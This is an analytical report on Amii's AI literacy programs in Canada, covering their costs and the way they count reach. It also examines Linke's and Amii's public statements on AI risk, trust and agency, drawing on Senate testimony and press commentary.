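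The school program provides kits for teachers and students, along with coaching, guest speakers and field trips. It covers ethics and AI's effects on society as well as how to use the tools, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Upper Bound focuses on AI literacy to better prepare future workers*. About 50,000 students and teachers had used it by May 2025. The $2.7 million that Alberta announced in April 2026 will pay to expand it.

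The energy program teaches AI skills, online and in person, to people moving into wind, solar, geothermal and hydrogen work. It costs about $1,730 per intended worker. In September 2025 the federal government gave smaller totals for the program, over $9 million for nearly 5,000 workers, or about $1,800 each, so the cost per worker has barely changed as the program has grown.

Amii sells professionals a year's access to its online platform, with 12 hours of core courses, for $139. The energy program costs more than 12 times as much per person. Live teaching and courses tailored to an industry are expensive, so the difference may be justified, but only if the workers gain much more than they would from the online platform. The cost per graduate is $1,730 only if everyone finishes. If half do, it doubles to about $3,470.

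Colleges and universities in the consortium receive a three-hour introductory course, teaching materials for subjects such as nursing and journalism, and up to $2,000 a year for travel to Upper Bound. Amii's *AI Workforce Readiness* page gives an original target of 25 institutions, and by September 2026 the consortium had 61. Google's parent company sells AI products and benefits when more people learn to use them, so its philanthropy here also serves its business. The student course is now part of the federal initiative, with funding until 2031.

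### The National AI Literacy Initiative

The Government of Canada (2026) launched the initiative with Amii on 9 September. It has separate courses for students, educators and the general public. All three teach participants to understand AI, then use it and, if they want to, build with it. The courses are also meant to teach them to judge AI-generated information, recognize bias and misinformation, and protect their privacy. Linke presents the initiative as a way to give people agency, while the Canadian Teachers' Federation (2026) objects that it puts adoption before safety.

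The student course takes three hours, and Amii planned a bilingual version for the end of September. Educators could begin with one chapter on 21 September, and five more were to follow during the fall. The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit in November that the course for the general public takes about 90 minutes (Cole, 2026, *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month*).

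Amii (2026) set 4 December as the launch date for the public course. As of 5 December, news outlets do not appear to have reported its opening. Solomon had promised a December rollout "for every single Canadian", but under the original plan, community organizations would offer the course first, and Amii would use their feedback to prepare a version that anyone could take online. People without a connection to a participating organization may therefore have to wait.

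The $13 million is about $12.40 for each of the 1.05 million students and educators the government hopes to reach, and less if members of the public are included. The cost per person is low because an online course costs little more to offer to a million people than to a thousand. But this figure is based on intended learners. If only one in ten finished, each completed course would cost about $124, close to the price of a year on Amii's paid platform.

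In June the government planned to train more than 3,000 educators, using learning kits in their classrooms. In September it expected to reach more than 50,000, which Amii says will take until 2031. Amii had already trained more than 6,600 teachers by September, so the June target was modest. The larger number may also partly reflect the format, since an online chapter is a much lighter form of training than a kit used in class.

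### From reach to learning

In May 2026, Amii said it had trained over 250,000 people. In September, it said it had "reached 1.3 million learners worldwide". Most of those learners seem to have had lighter contact with its programs than training.

The student consortium may account for much of the difference. Amii says the 61 colleges and universities that have joined represent more than 900,000 students, but many of those students may never have heard of the course. Amii does not break down the 1.3 million in its announcement, but 250,000 people trained, 900,000 students represented and 184,000 school kits add up to 1.33 million. If Amii calculated the figure this way, over two-thirds of the people it has "reached" are students whose institutions joined. By the same method, 90% of the federal target of a million students would have been met on the day of the launch.

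Amii reports 184,000 school kits but only about 2,370 teachers using them, or about 78 kits per teacher, so it is probably counting one kit for each student in a class. It has trained 6,600 teachers, far more than have used the kits, which suggests that many teachers attend a session but don't go on to use the kits.

Enrollment is a firmer measure because each person has to sign up. According to the early fact sheet, more than 23,000 students had enrolled in Amii's online courses since August 2019, so its teaching had a sizable audience near the start of Linke's tenure. But people often abandon free online courses, and Amii's headline totals don't show how many finished. Amii says its courses on online platforms such as Coursera have an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 from over 11,000 learners. People who enjoyed a course are more likely to finish and rate it, and a high rating doesn't show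 that they learned much.

Amii has used the consortium's money to commission two outside studies, one on the barriers to teaching AI in colleges and the other on the skills workers will need. Both could improve the courses, but neither study is described as a test of whether students learn from the courses. Amii also mentions no independent evaluation in its launch announcement for the national initiative.

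Such a test would be fairly easy to run because institutions join the consortium at different times. An outside team could randomly choose which of the waiting colleges start first, then give students at all of them the same practical tasks before and after the first group takes the course. The tasks might include finding false claims in an AI-written answer or deciding which personal details are safe to enter into a chatbot. If students at the first colleges improved more, the difference could be attributed to the course. Repeating the tasks six months later would show how much they remembered.

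The energy program needs a different measure, since its purpose is to help people work in a changing industry. Evaluators could compare the jobs and pay of people who took the training with those of similar workers still waiting for a place. For Amii's business clients, they could usefully check whether the model is still running a year later, what it has saved and whether the company kept the resident. Amii could collect much of this from its clients, including those whose projects failed.

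## Linke's public remarks on AI risk, safety and hype

In public, Linke usually presents the dangers of AI as reasons to teach people about it. In his published interviews he talks more about privacy, jobs and hesitant businesses than about catastrophe, and he often speaks to people he hopes will use the technology.

### A technology optimist

Linke calls himself a technology optimist, according to the notes for an undated episode of Edify Unfiltered, an Edmonton magazine's podcast. In Randall Anthony's *AI everywhere, with benefits for everyone*, a special report for *The Globe and Mail* from around 2023, he suggested using AI against forest fires, rising health-care costs, climate change and pandemics. He also said that AI had "potential for disruption" and suggested AI literacy as a way to deal with problems such as privacy and bias. He argued that the more people understand AI and join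 the conversation about it, the better the chance of a good result.

That works better for some problems than others. People who know that a chatbot may store what they type can keep medical details out of it. But when a bank uses a biased model to refuse loans, its customers may not know the model exists, and a course does not give them the right to inspect it.

Linke responded similarly to fears about jobs, saying that people without AI skills were more likely to lose their jobs to people who had them than to AI itself. This is a sensible reason to take a course in AI, but it leaves open how many jobs there will be. If AI lets three people do the work of four, one of the four will be out of work even if they all take the course, unless the firm finds more for them to do.

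In the March 2024 Amii interview in which he described the K-shaped gap, Linke complained about press coverage of AI. There was something new on the front page every day, he said, "and it's either doom and gloom or utopia". He was explaining why executives struggle to decide what to do, and he blamed the excited stories as much as the frightening ones. His remark that AI is "not scary once you actually start to dig in" was about the same executives' fear of spending a lot of money on something they didn't understand, so it shouldn't be quoted as his opinion of AI's dangers. Amii ran the interview to promote a course, and none of the questions was about harm, regulation or loss of control. The interview shows what Linke wants potential customers to hear, which may be quite different from what worries him.

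His own forecasts can be as excited as the coverage he complained about. In his boldest, reported by Amii in September 2025, he said Canada could create half of the next ten Googles within a decade. He hedged it with "I think" and was describing what Canada could do, not what it probably would do. Still, Canada has not produced a technology company of Google's size since Google was founded in 1998. It would also have to keep the new companies from moving their headquarters abroad, as most Canadian-led startups do. The prediction works better as a pitch than as a forecast, and Linke made it while sharing a stage with the minister who was considering Amii's funding request.

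He is more sober about individual projects. In Amii's *ICYMI*, from spring 2026, he discussed the often-quoted figure that 80% of AI projects fail. He said this should not deter anyone, because the most successful companies "fail their way to success" by trying ambitious things and learning from them. This reasoning suits a company that can afford several attempts. If each of five independent projects has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% ($1 - 0.8^5$), and any learning along the way improves the odds. A small firm that can pay for only one project has an 80% chance of failure. It might do better to wait and copy what worked elsewhere, although Linke's warning about an "almost insurmountable lead" is a reason not to wait.

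### The extinction warnings of 2023

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two of the most prominent signatories came from Amii's partner institutes: Yoshua Bengio of Mila and Geoffrey Hinton, the Vector Institute's chief scientific advisor. That June, Snyder (2023) reported in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* that other leading figures in Canadian AI objected. Nicole Janssen, who co-runs the Edmonton company AltaML, called the statement "outlandish" and said the focus on extinction distracted from reducing risks.

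Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Toronto language-model company Cohere, argued more specifically that even a superhuman AI could cause such a disaster only if people gave it access to virtually all of society's most sensitive systems, which he found close to unthinkable. His argument depends on people continuing to withhold that access. By September 2026, *Beyond AI Literacy* (Bains, 2026) had listed AI agents that can act without human oversight among the systems Canadians encounter. Such agents are far from running a country's critical systems, but they show that people will give AI more control when it is useful to them.

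Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, argued that people would make AI safe as they had with every earlier technology. The precedent is encouraging, but engineers made many of those technologies safe by studying accidents. That method fails if nobody can recover from the first serious accident, and the signatories were worried about this possibility.

The Vector Institute had taken a middle position a few weeks before the extinction statement, after Hinton voiced concern in *The New York Times* about the misuse of generative AI. The Vector Institute (2023) said that his cautions did not contradict its mission, and that ignoring the risks or pausing all AI research would both be "unhelpful".

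Linke's own position is harder to establish. In June 2023 he, Bengio, Hinton, Janssen and others attended a roundtable on AI hosted by Chrystia Freeland, then deputy prime minister. Janssen said afterwards that the participants had presented both sides of the existential question and were "all very closely aligned". Snyder does not report what Linke said, and that omission is not evidence for either view. Linke and Janssen both lead AI organizations in Edmonton and both stress the opportunity, but it would be a guess to say that they agree about the risk. A technology optimist can consistently believe that even a small chance of extinction deserves serious work, and the head of an institute might have reasons to stay out of a public argument involving its partners' most famous scientists.

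### Amii's evidence to the Senate

Stephanie Enders, Amii's chief delivery officer, set out the institute's position on risk in more detail on 25 March 2026, before the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, which was studying AI's impact in Canada (*Evidence*, 2026). Asked to rate her hope about AI from one to ten, she called herself "a hopeless optimist" and chose ten.

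Senator Marilou McPhedran asked which current uses of AI were premature or unsafe. Enders called misinformation from generative AI a huge risk, but did not name a use she would stop. She was mainly concerned with how a technology reaches the market. She said she would have reservations about any product whose makers had not openly discussed its risks and how to reduce them.

McPhedran then asked what would happen to the country if the witnesses were wrong to assume that the risks were manageable. Enders replied that someone must answer for the data used to train a model, and that whoever releases the model must answer for what it produces. Enders also said that industry and government share responsibility for governance, and that researchers inform them. This did not answer McPhedran's question, because knowing who was responsible helps little after a disaster that nobody can reverse. Dividing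 responsibility this way is reasonable for assigning blame after an ordinary failure, such as a chatbot giving bad advice.

Enders was more concrete about Amii's own projects. Before taking on industry work, staff use the United Nations' sustainable development goals to discuss what good or harm it might do at full scale. As they build, they document their choices in an algorithmic impact assessment, which sets out the system's likely effects; a data sheet, which explains where the training data came from; and a model card, which describes the model's purpose and performance. These records would help an outsider find a problem later. But Enders said that the initial discussion was "not a decision-making framework", and she gave no example of a result that would make Amii turn a project down.

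She also told senators that responsible practices make startups more attractive to customers and investors. This is true when the customer would suffer the harm, as a hospital would if its software leaked its records. The incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else, as when a company's cheap advertising tool also produces convincing fake news. Regulation exists largely for such cases, and stronger data privacy and data rights, the guardrail that Enders put first, would cover only some of them.

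When another senator raised Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, Enders pointed to the national institutes' joint work in the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The safety institute's research program, which CIFAR leads, includes CIPHER, a system for detecting foreign disinformation. CIPHER uses AI to identify potentially dangerous narratives and keeps a person involved in judging them. Amii fellow Matt Taylor and Amii postdoctoral researcher James Benoit contribute to the project, which Amii says has recently attracted early-stage investment.

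The human check matters because foreign propaganda is probably a small part of what Canadians post. If it made up 10,000 of a million messages, a detector that caught 90% of it and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 9,000 pieces of propaganda and 49,500 innocent messages. Without a reviewer, most of the people under suspicion would be Canadians expressing their own opinions.

CIPHER defends against people who spread falsehoods. Hinton and Bengio had signed a warning about extinction, a very different problem, though researchers call work on both "AI safety". Amii's part in the project therefore shows a commitment to one kind of safety research, but it doesn't show what the institute or Linke thinks about extinction.

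### Does literacy build trust?

When the federal government announced the National AI Literacy Initiative in September 2026, Linke told Amii that its free courses would help Canadians navigate a changing digital world "with confidence and trust". In its strategy, the government also connects AI literacy with trust, which it wants to increase partly so that more people will use AI.

Glenda Crisp, the Vector Institute's chief executive, gave the Senate committee supporting figures. She said that 69% of regular AI users trust the technology, compared with 5% of non-users, and that 45% of Canadians use it regularly while 55% never do. These figures imply that about 34% of Canadians trust AI ($0.45 \times 69 + 0.55 \times 5$). A 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found the same share willing to trust AI, so her numbers are at least plausible as a description.

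They don't show that training creates trust. People who distrust AI have a good reason to avoid it, so the same gap would appear even if using AI never changed anyone's mind. Someone can also use a chatbot every day, understand it poorly and trust it far too much. Enders told the senators that the people with greater trust mostly know one specific kind of AI, the chatbot.

Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta and an Amii fellow, criticized the federal AI strategy in *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (The Walrus, 2026). Attard-Frost wrote that the strategy calls trust its "North Star" but offers limited protection. Its rules are largely voluntary, and it does not commit the government to regulating any type of high-risk AI system under a specific law. Companies do not appear to have to comply with its certification or watermarking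 measures, and the government would not have to publish the findings of its safety investigations. Attard-Frost noted that the previous government's failed AI bill, though flawed, had included clear requirements and public disclosure.

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, reads the government's plans similarly. In National Magazine's *Canada’s AI strategy*, she said the government clearly has "no intention" of introducing a broad law on AI risk. Linke, by contrast, said Amii was "energized" by the strategy. In that statement, he welcomed its investment but did not discuss its rules, so he and Attard-Frost may disagree less than their reactions suggest.

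In the same article, Attard-Frost recommends public campaigns to build "civic AI literacy", along with town halls and a chance to comment on proposed laws, but argues that training will succeed only if Canadians already trust their institutions to protect them from harmful technology. Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian SHIELD Institute, a policy organization, used flying as an example. She trusts the aeroplane that takes her to Ottawa without being an expert on aviation, because regulators oversee it and it goes where it is supposed to. Her example shows that people often trust technology without understanding it, although Crisp had told senators that "trust comes from understanding".

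Many objections to AI also have little to do with how well people understand it. Marx's article in *The Tyee*, *On AI Safety Concerns, Mark Carney Is Out of Step with Canadians* (2026), pointed to protests over the energy and water that data centres use, artists whose work AI companies have taken, and parents worried about chatbots in schools. Taking Amii's courses would not necessarily change the mind of a Vancouver resident who objects to a data centre during water restrictions. In a poll Marx cites, 68% of Canadians wanted strict regulation of AI even if it slowed development.

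A better-informed public should sometimes trust AI less. According to Marx, the auditor general found that a federal chatbot for tax questions gave incorrect information 66% of the time. Anyone who learned this would be wise to stop relying on it. Marx was writing about Carney's government, not Linke, but the example is a problem for anyone who presents trust as a benefit of AI literacy.

### Agency

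Linke's stronger argument for the courses is that they give people agency. In an interview BetaKit published two days after the government announced the initiative, Jesse Cole asked him what the average Canadian needs to know to be AI literate. Linke said he had no specific metric, but that people need the agency to succeed as they bring AI into classrooms or deal with it in their own lives. "This isn't us charging in telling everybody what they need to do," he said. Amii tries to find out what people want and work from there. In Cole's summary, Linke also thinks literacy can help Canadians have difficult discussions about AI. At the announcement, he had said the aim was not to make everyone an expert, according to BetaKit's *Canada unveils national AI literacy initiative*.

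This addresses some of the criticism, because people with agency can decide against AI. Enders was more explicit before the Senate, saying that a big part of literacy is knowing when to say "not AI". Danica Pawlick-Potts, a York University researcher who supports AI literacy, told The Walrus that it should not become "a kind of propaganda" and that people who understand AI should feel able to refuse it. If the courses follow Enders' description, they should satisfy Pawlick-Potts on that point.

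They would not satisfy Cynthia Khoo, a technology lawyer, who objected in the same article that literacy leaves individuals to protect themselves against a far more powerful industry. In Vancouver, for example, the school board began giving chatbot accounts to students aged 13 and over in June 2026, while a parents' group gathered signatures for a two-year pause. A course might help those parents argue their case, but the board would still make the decision, so the agency Linke describes is less useful to them than to people who already have a choice.

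It may also conflict with the government's plans. Khoo says that learning about AI leads many people to opt out. If she is right, the courses could succeed by Linke's standard but disappoint a government that wants many more businesses to use AI. Amii has a stake in both outcomes, since it teaches the public about AI and earns money by helping companies adopt it. Fenwick McKelvey, who studies communication technology at Concordia University, asked how Canadians could make sense of AI if the people explaining it "are the same ones selling it". He did not name Amii, but his description fits it. In Amii's favour, the public course also covers AI's risks, which a simple sales pitch would leave out.

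Amii could answer the suspicion by measuring agency directly. Before and after the course, it could show learners a mix of reliable and unreliable AI tools and ask which they would use. Those who had learned something would accept more of the reliable tools and reject more of the unreliable ones. It would be a warning sign if learners came to trust both kinds more. A few months later, Amii could ask whether they had turned down or challenged a use of AI at work or school, and whether anyone had listened.
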